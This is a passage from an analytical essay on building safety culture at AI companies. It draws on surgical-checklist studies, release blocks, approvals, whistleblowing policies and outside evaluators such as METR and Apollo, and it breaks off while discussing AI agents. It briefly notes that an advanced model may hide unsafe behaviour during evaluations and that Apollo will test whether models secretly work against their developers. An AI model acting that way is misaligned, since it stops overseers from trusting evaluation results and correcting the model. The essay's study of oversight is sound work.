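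*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patients before and after eight hospitals in eight countries adopted the checklist. From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) made a similar before-and-after comparison there. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) reported a randomised trial in two Norwegian hospitals, where five surgical specialties started using the checklist one after another in random order.

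| Study | Patients or operations | Deaths, before and after | Complications, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues, 8 hospitals | 7,688 | 1.5% and 0.8% | 11.0% and 7.0% |
| Urbach and colleagues, 101 hospitals | 215,711 | 0.71% and 0.65% (not significant) | 3.86% and 3.82% (not significant) |
| Haugen and colleagues, 2 hospitals | 4,475 | 1.6% and 1.0% (not significant) | 19.9% and 11.5% |

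One explanation for the Ontario result is that many teams there did not really use the checklist. The surgeon Atul Gawande, whose research group helped to develop it, made this argument in reply. Hospitals reported using the checklist in 92 per cent of operations at first and in at least 98 per cent afterwards, but nobody checked these reports. According to Gawande's *When checklists work and when they don’t*, British hospitals also reported near-universal use, while observers found that teams followed the critical elements in only 9 per cent of cases. In an editorial quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?*, Lucian Leape suggested that the person responsible for the paperwork would make sure every box was ticked. Gawande added that Ontario's programme involved no team training, although 97 of the 101 hospitals told Urbach and colleagues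 that they had used some special intervention or educational programme.

Another explanation is that the 2009 study by Haynes and colleagues overstated the benefit. In *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) pointed out that the claimed effect was larger than the combined effect of everything on the list, and that before-and-after comparisons are known for making treatments look better than they are. One hospital's results in the 2009 study support their suspicion. There, 94 per cent of patients received all six of the measured steps both before and after the checklist was introduced, yet complications fell from 11.6 to 7.0 per cent. Either the new team briefings helped a great deal or something besides the checklist had changed.

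Ontario may also have had less room to improve. Its death rate before the checklist was already lower than the rate the eight hospitals reached with it, partly because Ontario's figures included many eye operations and other day surgery. A summary by the US health research agency AHRQ suggests that checklists may not help where complications are already rare.

Gawande and Urbach also disagreed about whether the Ontario study was large enough. It was large enough to rule out a halving of deaths, but not the 18 per cent reduction that Gawande cites from 74 US veterans' hospitals, where staff had a day of team training. Its margin of error runs from a fall of about 20 per cent in the odds of death to a rise of 3 per cent.

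The Norwegian trial is stronger evidence because specialties started using the checklist in random order. Its headline figure overstates the effect a little, since it covers only operations in which the team completed all three parts of the checklist, and teams tend to skip checklists in emergencies. Counting every operation after the introduction reduces the fall in complications from 8.4 to 7.5 percentage points. Scotland's hospitals introduced the checklist as part of a national safety programme, and *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reports a relative fall of 36.6 per cent in surgical deaths there, with no similar improvement among patients who did not have surgery. Checklists probably help, but by less than the 2009 figures suggest, and only if the team carries out the steps.

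None of this establishes that checklists work by making omissions unthinkable. Haynes and colleagues began collecting results in the first week of use and their study lasted less than a year, which is too short a time for most staff to have forgotten any other way of working. Even with the checklist in use, teams took all six measured steps for only 57 per cent of patients. Haynes and colleagues also noted that team members go through the list aloud in front of one another, so everyone knows whether a step has happened. A surgeon who has forgotten the antibiotics may remember because a nurse asks, which is closer to the policing account.

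*Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates* describes an Australian study in which surgical teams used the checklist at the start of 99 per cent of operations but at the end of only 2 per cent. One possible reason is that the checklist's first two pauses come just before steps that have to happen, the anaesthetic and the first cut, whereas no event triggers the last. An AI company that wants engineers to read a test log should therefore attach the reading to a fixed event, such as giving the model its release number, instead of asking them to do it "before launch".

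### How a form made "no" unthinkable

At one hospital, a routine stopped staff from considering the option of telling the truth. For *Surgical safety checklist compliance process as a moral hazard*, Facey, Baxter and colleagues (2024) watched 51 operations at a large Ontario teaching hospital between 2017 and 2019. Nurses had to record on a computer that the team had completed the checklist, and they often ticked every box before the surgeon had made a cut. The box for the discussion at the end of the operation was always ticked, though teams rarely held that discussion.

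The nurses had good reasons. An empty box could be returned to them as an error weeks later, when they no longer remembered the operation, and surgeons could be hostile when asked whether they had done their part. The form allowed "no", but most nurses did not see it as a workable answer, and some did not consider it an option at all. One nurse wrote that a chart could not be completed without a "yes".

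The study covers a single hospital, some years after Urbach and colleagues collected their data, so it can't establish how far the 98 per cent compliance in Ontario reflected actual practice. It does show how easily staff can come to take a record for granted while the practice it records lapses. In an AI company, the equivalent would be a release form on which engineers tick "safety evaluation complete" automatically.

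### Blocking the unsafe step

A forcing function is a device that prevents the next step until someone has taken the safe one. For example, a microwave oven will not run with its door open. *Unsafe at any AUC* quotes a writer on factory safety who in 1915 wanted machines that made it "mechanically necessary" for a worker to perform the safety act before going on. At an AI company, the release software could block a model's publication until it had received the test's final results.

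This makes the unsafe step unavailable, which is different from unthinkable. The engineer may want to release on Tuesday, know exactly how she would do it, and be annoyed that she can't. The consideration model therefore needs a third factor:

P(unsafe release) = P(option considered) × P(chosen if considered) × P(block fails)

Suppose that release leads consider releasing on partial results in 80 per cent of late tests, that they would choose to do so in 40 per cent of those cases, and that the block fails one time in twenty. The rate of unsafe release is then 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.05, or 1.6 per cent. If a manager hands out an override code for urgent launches and leads use it whenever they want to, the rate rises to 0.80 × 0.40, or 32 per cent, because the block never changed how often leads considered an unsafe release or wanted to make one.

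A block might still change people's thinking over the years. Someone who joins after the block is in place, and has never seen a model released without final results, may come to see those results as part of a release. Berger and Luckmann's account of how newcomers absorb habits makes this plausible, but none of the studies above tested it. It is just as likely that people who keep running into the block keep thinking about ways round it.

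How well a block works depends largely on what it checks. The hospital's form required a tick, so staff ticked it. A release system that asks an engineer to confirm that testing is complete encourages the same response. A system that reads the results directly from the test software is harder to get past with a false statement. It should also count the test cases. Otherwise, the smaller test that finishes on Monday night will allow the release just as the full one does.

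Blocks can also make people less attentive. *Unsafe at any AUC* cites research finding that people who serve as a backup to an automated system become complacent and lose track of what it is doing. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a woman walking her bicycle across the road, and footage from inside the car showed that the safety driver was in no position to act as a reliable backup. An engineer who trusts the release software to catch every incomplete test may stop looking at the results herself.

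### What newcomers learn

A company can most easily make a practice seem like a plain fact to new hires, because they don't remember the argument that produced it. On the cognitive account, new hires should learn the release routine in their first week, from people who follow it, before they hear about exceptions. Teams should also grow slowly, so that newcomers have enough experienced colleagues to copy. If a team of eight takes on eight people at once, half the team will never have seen a release.

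Routines need reasons, though, or newcomers drop them when circumstances change, and explaining the reason usually means mentioning the shortcut. Stories may avoid this problem. *Unsafe at any AUC* recounts that the US Navy cut safety-critical work from the planned overhaul of the submarine USS Scorpion to return it to service sooner, and that it is the only vessel covered by the Navy's hull safety programme to have been lost in an accident. A recruit who hears this learns that people cut overhauls short, but she also associates the shortcut with disaster before she has a deadline of her own. Phillips and Cushman found that people in a hurry leave acts they already consider wrong out of their options. A good story for an AI company would therefore involve a shortcut that looks harmless, such as a reduced test, because engineers are least likely to have classed it as wrong.

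Nobody seems to have tested whether stories have this effect on engineers. Taken together, studies of safety training found large gains in knowledge but much smaller gains in voluntary safety activity, so a company should not expect too much from a talk in an engineer's first week.

### Hiring people who already share the assumptions

It may be quicker to hire people who already find the unsafe option absurd. *Building a Culture of Safety for AI* argues that managers who want safety will not get it from a large staff who don't care about it, and complains that AI companies were not hiring people who care about safety culture. It adds that the industry took its habits from academia, where few researchers think about the risks of their work, and from start-ups that prized speed.

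AI companies have a supply of recruits who care about risk. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) studies the community that grew up around effective altruism (a movement about doing the most good with one's time and money) and the fear that AI could destroy humanity. It concludes that the community's online forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions reinforce one another. As an illustration, it describes an imagined student who joins a university group, reads the same books and forums as the other members, takes a job building language models, and later realises that the community that influenced her decisions is also shaping how companies and governments think about AI.

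Such a recruit is attractive to a manager who believes the cognitive account, because her assumptions are already in place. Ahmed and co-authors see a danger in that. They write, in a passage quoted in *Unsafe at any AUC*, that the community has "converged around a narrow set of technical solutions" and does not engage with outside work. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes the related point that these researchers, by building their own intellectual world, escaped academia's burdens and perhaps lost some of its strengths.

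Shared blind spots make a group of reviewers less likely to catch an unfamiliar hazard. Suppose five reviewers each have a 30 per cent chance of spotting one. If they think independently, the chance that at least one of them spots it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. If they have read the same things and whatever one misses they all miss, the chance is 30 per cent, the same as with a single reviewer.

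Independent checks could make up for some of this, but they seem to be rare. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten papers on making AI systems behave as intended, and none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main claim. This is weak evidence, because the sample is tiny and one person did all the coding.

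People who fear extinction may still approve a reduced test, so shared beliefs about catastrophe are also not the shared assumptions that the cognitive account needs. Engineers from aviation or nuclear power might be better recruits for this purpose, and their blind spots would differ from those of the AI safety community. David Robinson remarked on the absence of such engineers from OpenAI.

### Absolute rules

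A company can also forbid certain acts outright, so that nobody calculates whether they are worthwhile. One such rule is "No release before the final results". Adding "unless the expected benefit exceeds the risk" would require the engineer to think about the unsafe option every time. An absolute rule also draws on the discomfort people feel about taboo trade-offs, because it makes even the calculation seem improper.

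Such rules can be justified even if waiting is sometimes the wrong choice. Suppose waiting is right in all twenty of a company's late tests in a year, but tired people with a launch date decide wrongly one time in ten. The chance of at least one wrong release is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. *Unsafe at any AUC* argues similarly that, when someone raises a concern, what matters is whether the organisation agreed beforehand to treat it as decisive instead of "relitigating the issue each time".

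But waiting is sometimes wrong. If attackers are exploiting a flaw in the current model and the new version fixes it, two more days of testing could do more harm than an early release. If the rule has no exceptions, the engineer must either do the harmful thing or break the rule and teach her colleagues that it can be broken. Adding an exception brings the option back, as it did in the companies' safety frameworks. One compromise is to keep the rule absolute for the release team and let someone with no stake in the launch date suspend it. The team then has no decision to make, though a lead who knows the rule can be suspended may well start asking for that.

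### The questioning attitude

The industries with the longest experience of preventing disasters ask their staff to question things rather than take them for granted. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lists a "questioning attitude" among the traits of a healthy safety culture, meaning that workers avoid complacency and keep challenging existing conditions. According to *Unsafe at any AUC*, high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous operations with very few accidents, pay attention to small irregularities and use overlapping responsibilities so that people can check one another's work.

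This is a serious objection to everything in the cognitive designer's toolkit. An engineer who takes the safety test for granted will not skip it, but she will also not ask whether it still measures anything. The habit that keeps her from considering a worse option can also keep her from considering a better one, such as a different test or no release at all. NASA's managers reached that point when they no longer considered the case for calling the shuttle unsafe to fly. AI adds a difficulty that most engineering does not have, since Navaie notes that an advanced model may hide unsafe behaviour during an evaluation, so a clean result can be a reason for suspicion.

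A company can expect engineers to follow a rule without reconsidering it each time and still question the hazard analysis behind it. Airline pilots don't debate before each take-off whether to run the checklist, but the industry rewrites its checklists after accidents. On this model, an engineer waits for her test without considering whether to skip it, and every few months she and others meet to discuss what the test is missing.

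The separation works if the sceptical meetings are more than a formality. *Unsafe at any AUC* recommends giving "curmudgeons" the job of imagining the worst, to counter the optimism of technology companies. But it also cites experiments in which an appointed devil's advocate had little effect when the others knew the dissent was only for show. A critic also needs independence, access to information and some influence over decisions.

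Timing is a harder problem, because a hazard can appear before the meeting. OpenAI's testers sensed that something was off with the sycophantic update shortly before its launch, when people are least likely to question a fixed routine. A company could build questioning into the routine with a rule that any result nobody can explain stops the release until someone explains it. Engineers could then follow a habit and still respond to surprises, but the rule would work only if somebody noticed that a result was odd.

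### Culture as something to install

The sociologist Susan Silbey criticises the whole approach on more basic grounds. *Talking about safety and culture* reports that more than 2,250 articles mentioned safety culture between 2000 and 2007, compared with 570 in the previous decade and none before 1980. In *Taming Prometheus*, Silbey (2009) distinguishes three ideas of culture in these discussions: an attitude that causes safe behaviour, a feature that managers can engineer into an organisation, and something that emerges from what people do together and can't be determined in advance. She argues that the first two fail because they treat culture as an ordinary cause, when it is both a product of people's actions and the setting for them.

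*Unsafe at any AUC* applies this to AI companies. It warns against treating culture like an operating system that one can install, and says the elements of a safety culture are not "deployable artifacts with predictable risk-reduction effects". Defaults, stories and hiring criteria can look like such artefacts, especially when managers present them in slides.

The criticism applies less to a lock on the release software, which works whatever anyone believes, as long as nobody has the code. It applies more strongly to stories, hiring, and routines meant to become so habitual that nobody can imagine an alternative, because these depend on how people interpret what management has done. Surgical teams given much the same checklist used it properly in some hospitals and merely filled it in at others.

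Silbey's view also draws attention to power, which the cognitive account tends to leave out. In the Ontario hospital, surgeons generally led the checklist, but nurses had to vouch for it and had no authority to make a surgeon stop. *Unsafe at any AUC* describes culture as what allows a junior pilot to override a senior one, and adds that the override holds only if the organisation has already decided to accept a short-term loss. If an AI company copied the form, the lock and the training course but had tests certified by a junior evaluator who couldn't delay the launch, she would probably learn to sign off as a formality.

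## Organisational design if norms work through colleagues' expectations

A manager who believes the policing account can talk openly about shortcuts, and will try to raise the chance that colleagues notice a shortcut (p in the policing formula) and the social penalty if they do (s). The manager will also want engineers to believe that their colleagues follow the norm.

### Showing colleagues the work

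The engineer who worked from home took the shortcut because she thought her colleagues were unlikely to notice. The easiest way to make them more likely to notice is to give other teams access to test logs and circulate a summary that people will read.

The summary has to show the part of the work that an engineer could skimp on. An engineer could truthfully write "Safety evaluation complete" after running either the full test or the smaller one that finishes on Monday night. With "400 of 2,000 cases run", someone from another team can see the difference without understanding the test. If the launch date is the most prominent number on the page, engineers will work hardest on meeting it.

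Some companies already share evaluation results with staff. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework committed it to giving staff summaries of evaluation results, whereas OpenAI's let employees request them. The difference could matter because an employee who has to ask for the results hints that she doubts them.

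A manager could also publish how often teams wait for late tests. In Bicchieri and Xiao's experiment, participants followed what others had done when it conflicted with what others approved of, so a notice that leads waited for 19 of the last 20 late tests should have more effect than a speech about the value of testing. But if they waited for only 12 of 20, every lead would learn that two in five tests ended early. Publishing only the good figures would work until staff noticed that some were missing. A company with a poor record should probably block early releases first and publish the rate once it has improved.

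### Second approval and rewards for objecting

Requiring a second person to approve each release makes one colleague responsible for noticing shortcuts. Suppose a lead could save two days by taking a shortcut but would lose five days' worth of goodwill if caught. If the approver opens the test results for half the requests, the lead's expected loss is 2.5 days, more than she would save, so she waits. If the approver opens only a third, the expected loss is about 1.7 days, and the lead takes the shortcut.

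Adding a second approver can make matters worse if each relies on the other. If two approvers each open a quarter of the requests, the chance that at least one of them looks is 1 − 0.75², or about 44 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for one approver alone. Giving them different questions would help. One could check whether every case ran, and the other whether the test measures the intended danger. The release software should choose the approvers, because a lead in a hurry will choose a friend.

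Approvers also need a reason to refuse. An objection annoys people immediately, while its benefit is usually an accident that never happens. Suppose that an approver loses a day's worth of goodwill each time she objects, that she turns out to be right one time in ten, and that the company thanks her only when she is right. If the thanks are worth five days of goodwill to her, she can expect to gain half a day for each day she loses, and will let most things through. Managers therefore have to reward reasonable objections even when they turn out to be unnecessary. They should not count objections, though, or approvers will object to trivial things to reach a total. Acting on an objection may be the best reward. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra over its researchers' security concerns, other staff learned that such concerns could change a release.

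### Where safety staff should sit

Safety staff inside a product team see more of its work than safety staff outside it. An evaluator who has lunch with the release lead hears that a test is late and why, and can ask about it before anyone has promised a customer a date. Her opinion also influences the lead more. The cashiers in Mas and Moretti's study responded most to colleagues they often worked with, and a lead may care more about disappointing a teammate than about a query from someone in another building.

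But the evaluator's teammates also influence her. She may have worked on the launch for months and may depend on the team's manager for her next promotion. Separate safety staff can object without damaging friendships or their own launch, but, like NASA's outside inspectors, they often depend on what the team tells them.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an evaluator inside the team notices 70 per cent of shortcuts and objects to 40 per cent of those, while one outside the team notices 30 per cent and objects to 90 per cent of those. The first objects to 28 per cent of all shortcuts and the second to 27 per cent, so neither arrangement is clearly better. If the evaluator works with the team but a separate safety department sets her pay and promotion, she might notice 70 per cent and object to 70 per cent of those, or 49 per cent of the total. Moving her to another team every year or so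 would limit how far she comes to see the launch as her own.

The published frameworks describe arrangements for senior decisions. Risk managers distinguish the people who take decisions and own the risks (the "first line") from those who advise and challenge them (the "second line"). Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions on training and deployment and oversees the company's policy, but Stelling and colleagues could not tell which line the officer belongs to. If one person does both jobs, nobody challenges the approvals. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews evidence and makes recommendations. The company's leaders can decide without the group, although the board can reverse their decisions. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit, in which staff independent of a decision check how it was made.

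### What companies promise on culture

The ratings also covered what companies promise about their culture.

| What the framework promises | Highest scores | Other scores |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness of risk in daily work | NVIDIA 75%, Anthropic 50%, xAI 50% | Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less |
| Protection for people who speak up | Anthropic 90%, G42 90%, Microsoft 75%, xAI 75% | OpenAI 25%, and most of the rest 10% or less |
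| People able to challenge management | OpenAI 50%, G42 50%, NVIDIA 50% | Seven scored 10% or less |
| Freedom for outside evaluators to report without interference | None | All twelve scored 0% |

The chipmaker NVIDIA received its score for promising to interview engineering teams about early signs of risk and to hold regular safety drills. G42 is a technology company in the United Arab Emirates.

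These scores measure documents, and Stelling and colleagues caution that a company's practice may be better or worse than its promises. xAI scored 75 per cent for protecting people who speak up, yet the Future of Life Institute later found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. OpenAI's 25 per cent is probably too low, because its promise to protect staff from retaliation appears in a separate policy rather than in its framework.

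The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further than most of these frameworks. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to promoting a healthy risk culture. The signs it lists include leaders who explain the company's framework to staff, staff who can challenge decisions about severe risks, and enough independence for those who assess the risks. They also include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and reporting channels that people use and that lead to action. Signing is voluntary, but it is one way for a company to show compliance with the EU's AI Act.

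On the policing account, the survey is the most useful item on that list. If most engineers would welcome an objection but believe their colleagues would not, publishing the result corrects the mistake without anyone having to object first. But staff may doubt that a survey run by their employer is anonymous, and a company could meet this part of the code with a reassuring average that hides one frightened team.

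### Channels for raising a concern

An engineer who thinks a colleague has cut a test short can ask them about it. Formal channels are for cases where asking has failed or the person to ask is her manager. A formal report brings in the company's sanctions, which work differently from colleagues' disapproval, but protecting people who report also makes it less risky to object informally.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, separates misconduct from "AI safety concerns", such as gaps in testing or weak safeguards. Staff can report either kind anonymously through a line that the compliance team runs. The company aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two working days and to send an update within 30 days. The policy forbids retaliation, which it defines to include deliberately isolating someone who raised a concern. Isolation is the quiet punishment that colleagues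 are most likely to use, but it would be hard to prove if, for example, eight people had each stopped inviting the person to meetings.

The process for safety concerns is weaker than the one for misconduct. According to the policy, it is not a formal investigation, and its aim is to find out whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. Compliance can refer the matter to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee, but it can also conclude that the appropriate people have already decided. The executives who told two employees that tests had to move as fast as possible were presumably the appropriate people, so an employee in that position might learn only that her warning had reached those who had already rejected it.

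The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that advises AI company staff, had reviewed OpenAI's earlier three-page policy on raising concerns. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) judged the new 13-page version the most comprehensive of any leading AI company, and found that it fully or partly addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. The new policy still offered no appeal and no direct route to the board's safety committee. It left unclear how independent the compliance team is and whether staff could enforce the ban on retaliation in court. It also did not promise figures on how many people use the reporting channel or what happens to their reports, so employees cannot know whether their colleagues trust it.

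Anthropic lets staff anonymously notify the Responsible Scaling Officer if they think the company is breaking its scaling policy, and has promised a way to take complaints about the officer to the board. It also promised not to use non-disparagement clauses, which ban people from criticising a company, in ways that would stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly. Microsoft lets staff report concerns anonymously through its existing channels. According to AIWI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their whistleblowing policies by January 2026.

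### What the law protects

In 2024, news broke that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it or lose their vested shares. The company apologised and promised not to enforce them. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) explains that the law at the time gave little protection to people who reported a danger. California's general whistleblower statute protected only those who reported lawbreaking, and hardly any law covered the development of AI. So an employee who told a government agency that her company had misrepresented a dangerous test result might have had no remedy if the company dismissed her.

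California's Senate Bill 53 narrowed this gap by protecting staff who report critical risks from the most advanced models. According to AIWI, the law also requires companies to provide an anonymous channel, update whistleblowers monthly during an investigation, report to officers and directors every quarter and remind employees of their rights every year. OpenAI's policy meets the basic requirements but does not mention monthly updates or quarterly reports, though the company may provide both in practice.

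The law also allows fines of up to $1 million when a company breaks its own framework. A release with no safety test may therefore be illegal if the framework requires one. Running the smaller test that finishes on Monday night is probably legal, because the framework does not specify how large a test must be, and one reduced test would seldom amount to a critical risk. So the law protects engineers best in the cases their colleagues are most likely to notice.

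The EU's whistleblowing directive protects employees, former employees, contractors and job applicants who report possible breaches of EU law to their company or the authorities. It protects people who go public only in limited circumstances, such as when the company or an authority failed to act in time, or when the public is in imminent danger. OpenAI sets out these circumstances in an appendix for its European staff. A bill in the US Congress would protect reports of "substantial and specific" dangers from AI, but not reports to the media. It had not become law by January 2026.

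People who report only inside their company can be more exposed to retaliation than those who go to the authorities. The US Supreme Court has ruled that the main federal protection for whistleblowers in the securities markets covers only people who have reported to the regulator. AIWI cites research in which internal whistleblowers made up more than 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under federal law. That figure alone does not show that internal reporting is riskier, since most people who raise a concern probably do so internally first. AIWI advises consulting an independent lawyer before escalating anything serious.

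### Outsiders inside the company

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both gave outside evaluators places inside the company, on different terms.

Anthropic gave six people from METR company computers, office space and access to internal systems much like its own risk assessment teams have, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The six may not see customer data, legally privileged material or details of how the models are built. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes but can require it to remove information in narrow categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Anthropic staff may share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators have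 less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons part of Anthropic's risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's August risk report took place under older terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review. Anthropic asked for no removals, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could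 tell.

A later review, published in November, had far more access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the danger from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to a passage quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the public report omits some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk because Anthropic had them removed, so readers know that evidence is missing but cannot judge it.

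OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, the same week that California sued the company. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state alleges that OpenAI's culture "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety". Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will check the quality of the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mostly for OpenAI's own researchers.

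The assessors can see unreleased models, training data and monitoring records, but they have less access than employees do, although Sam Altman promised employee-level access in September. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that Apollo's team of six has four months, while Transluce has six weeks and may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. None of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen these arrangements, for which no standards exist yet.

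### Why staff may hold back from reviewers

Nobody seems to have measured whether staff censor themselves in front of these assessors, but OpenAI's terms give them reasons to. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so the company learns who made contact. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it in another way. An engineer who mentions a skipped check can therefore expect Apollo to ask OpenAI to confirm it, and if only three people knew about it, her managers may guess who talked.

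The list also reduces the number of people who might speak. Suppose ten engineers know about a skipped check, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of telling an assessor. If all ten can talk freely, the chance that the assessor hears of it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. If only two are on the list, it is 36 per cent, and if caution halves each one's chance of speaking, it is 19 per cent.

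The dismissals of October 2026 may add to this caution, because they partly concerned work with an outside evaluator. One of the three researchers, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Other staff can't tell exactly what the three did wrong, so their safest course is to tell evaluators less than the rules allow. thezvi calls this a potential chilling effect.

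Letting assessors read internal messages would reveal more of what staff think, but probably only for a while. Engineers who knew METR was reading a channel might voice their doubts in private conversations instead, much as hospital staff washed their hands for an auditor and stopped when the auditor left. Private interviews, which METR has asked AI companies to allow, would avoid some of this problem if published reports left out details that identify the speaker.

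Assessors may hold back too. If colleagues' expectations influence engineers, they should also influence the six METR employees who spend months working inside Anthropic and will want to be invited back next year. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, where examiners work inside the largest banks, but AI companies choose their own assessors. Rotating individual assessors regularly and having colleagues outside the company review their drafts would reduce the company's influence on them.

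### Three objections to policing by design

Monitoring can replace people's own reasons for following a norm, as may have happened in the hospitals that dropped their badges. An engineer who waits because she cares about strangers may come to think she is waiting for the sake of the log, and stop waiting when nobody reads it. A company that opens its test logs should therefore expect to keep them open. Who does the monitoring may also matter. A colleague who asks why a test stopped early can be curious or helpful, whereas an automatic warning copied to a manager makes the engineer a suspect.

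The same tools can also enforce speed, as peer pressure did in Barker's teams. If a company publishes each team's results, including how many days its launches slipped, teams may start to question a colleague who asks for two more days of testing. Leaving out the delays would help a little, but people would still remember who delayed a launch. The manager has to make the delay count in the engineer's favour, for example by moving the team's targets whenever a safety test delays a launch. In the formula, this reduces g, the gain from the shortcut.

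Visible compliance can become an empty routine, with approvers signing off releases as automatically as Ontario's nurses ticked the boxes on the surgical checklist. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi argues that determined people can get around any rule, so rules without a culture behind them offer no hope. That is too strong for rules that software enforces, but it is fair for rules that only require a signature. An organisation can guard against automatic approval by adding an obviously incomplete test to the approval queue every few months and counting how many approvers catch it. It should tell approvers about this in advance, or they may take it for a trap.

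### Where the two designs conflict

The two accounts lead to opposite advice about listing shortcuts. On the policing account, a release team should list beforehand every way someone could make a test look finished, so that colleagues know what to look for. On the cognitive account, the team should avoid writing such a list because it would teach leads shortcuts, most of which they had never thought of.

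As a rough rule, the consideration model implies that listing a shortcut is worth the risk if most leads already know it. If leads think of a shortcut in 10 per cent of late tests and take it in 40 per cent of those cases, they take it in 4 per cent of late tests overall. After the list circulates, every lead considers the shortcut, so the list makes releases safer only if the share who take it falls from 40 per cent to below 4. But if leads already think of the shortcut in 80 per cent of late tests and take it in 10 per cent of those cases, the starting rate is 8 per cent, and the share who take it has to fall only from 10 per cent to below 8.

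A company could also give the list only to approvers, so that they know what to look for and the leads learn nothing new. This works if approvers are a separate group, but if engineers take turns approving, every lead will have read the list within a year.

Open debate about exceptions creates the same conflict. Suppose a lead asks to release on partial results because the new version fixes a flaw that attackers are using. If the whole team hears the arguments, everyone learns what colleagues accept, and nobody can mistake silence for approval. But everyone also learns that exceptions are possible, and the next request can cite this one, as NASA's waivers cited earlier flights. If people with no stake in the launch decide the request, they can publish their reasons after the release and rule that the exception covers only that release. Later leads will still know about the exception, but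 they will have to make their own case from the beginning.

Punishing breaches openly, which raises s, creates another conflict, since Zucker argued that sanctions suggest that the forbidden act has its attractions.

A company that doesn't know which account is right can start with measures that suit both. For example, its release software can automatically move the launch date when a test runs late, count the test cases and show everyone the count. This makes a shortcut more likely to be noticed without mentioning one. The company should put off lists and open debates until it has some evidence, because it can't make people forget a list once it has published it.

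This caution has no benefit where staff already think about the unsafe option. People at OpenAI and Anthropic argue openly about releasing the strongest models, so the companies lose nothing by debating that question fully, and they gain from protecting those who object. New hazards also need open discussion, even if it suggests new shortcuts, because neither habit nor colleagues can guard against a hazard that nobody has described.

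For the small routines in between, the company could run a trial with shortcuts that its release software already blocks. It would give the list to a random half of its teams and count the blocked attempts in both halves. If the teams that had seen the list made more attempts, the company would know that the list prompts people to try shortcuts, without having released anything that was incompletely tested.

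## What changes when AI agents do the engineers' work

By late 2026 the engineer with the late test would probably tell an AI agent to run it and then read the agent's summary. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company was merging by May 2026, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025. Google says AI now writes 75 per cent of its new code, The Decoder reported. In January, Boris Cherny of Anthropic said he had submitted 22 changes in one day and 27 the day before, all written by Claude (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by mid-August agents were doing 3.1 days of work in its research organisation for every day that a person worked.

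OpenAI adds that people still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. The release lead therefore still chooses between a Tuesday and a Thursday release. Agents now make many of the smaller choices behind that decision, such as how many test cases to run, what to do when some crash, and how to describe the result.

### The shortcut arrives as a proposal

Particular steps in an engineer's work trigger her safety habits, and an agent takes over many of those steps. An engineer who writes a login page by hand may check the user's identity without thinking when she reaches the line where the check goes. When she asks an agent for the page, she describes what the page should do, and nothing reminds her of the check.

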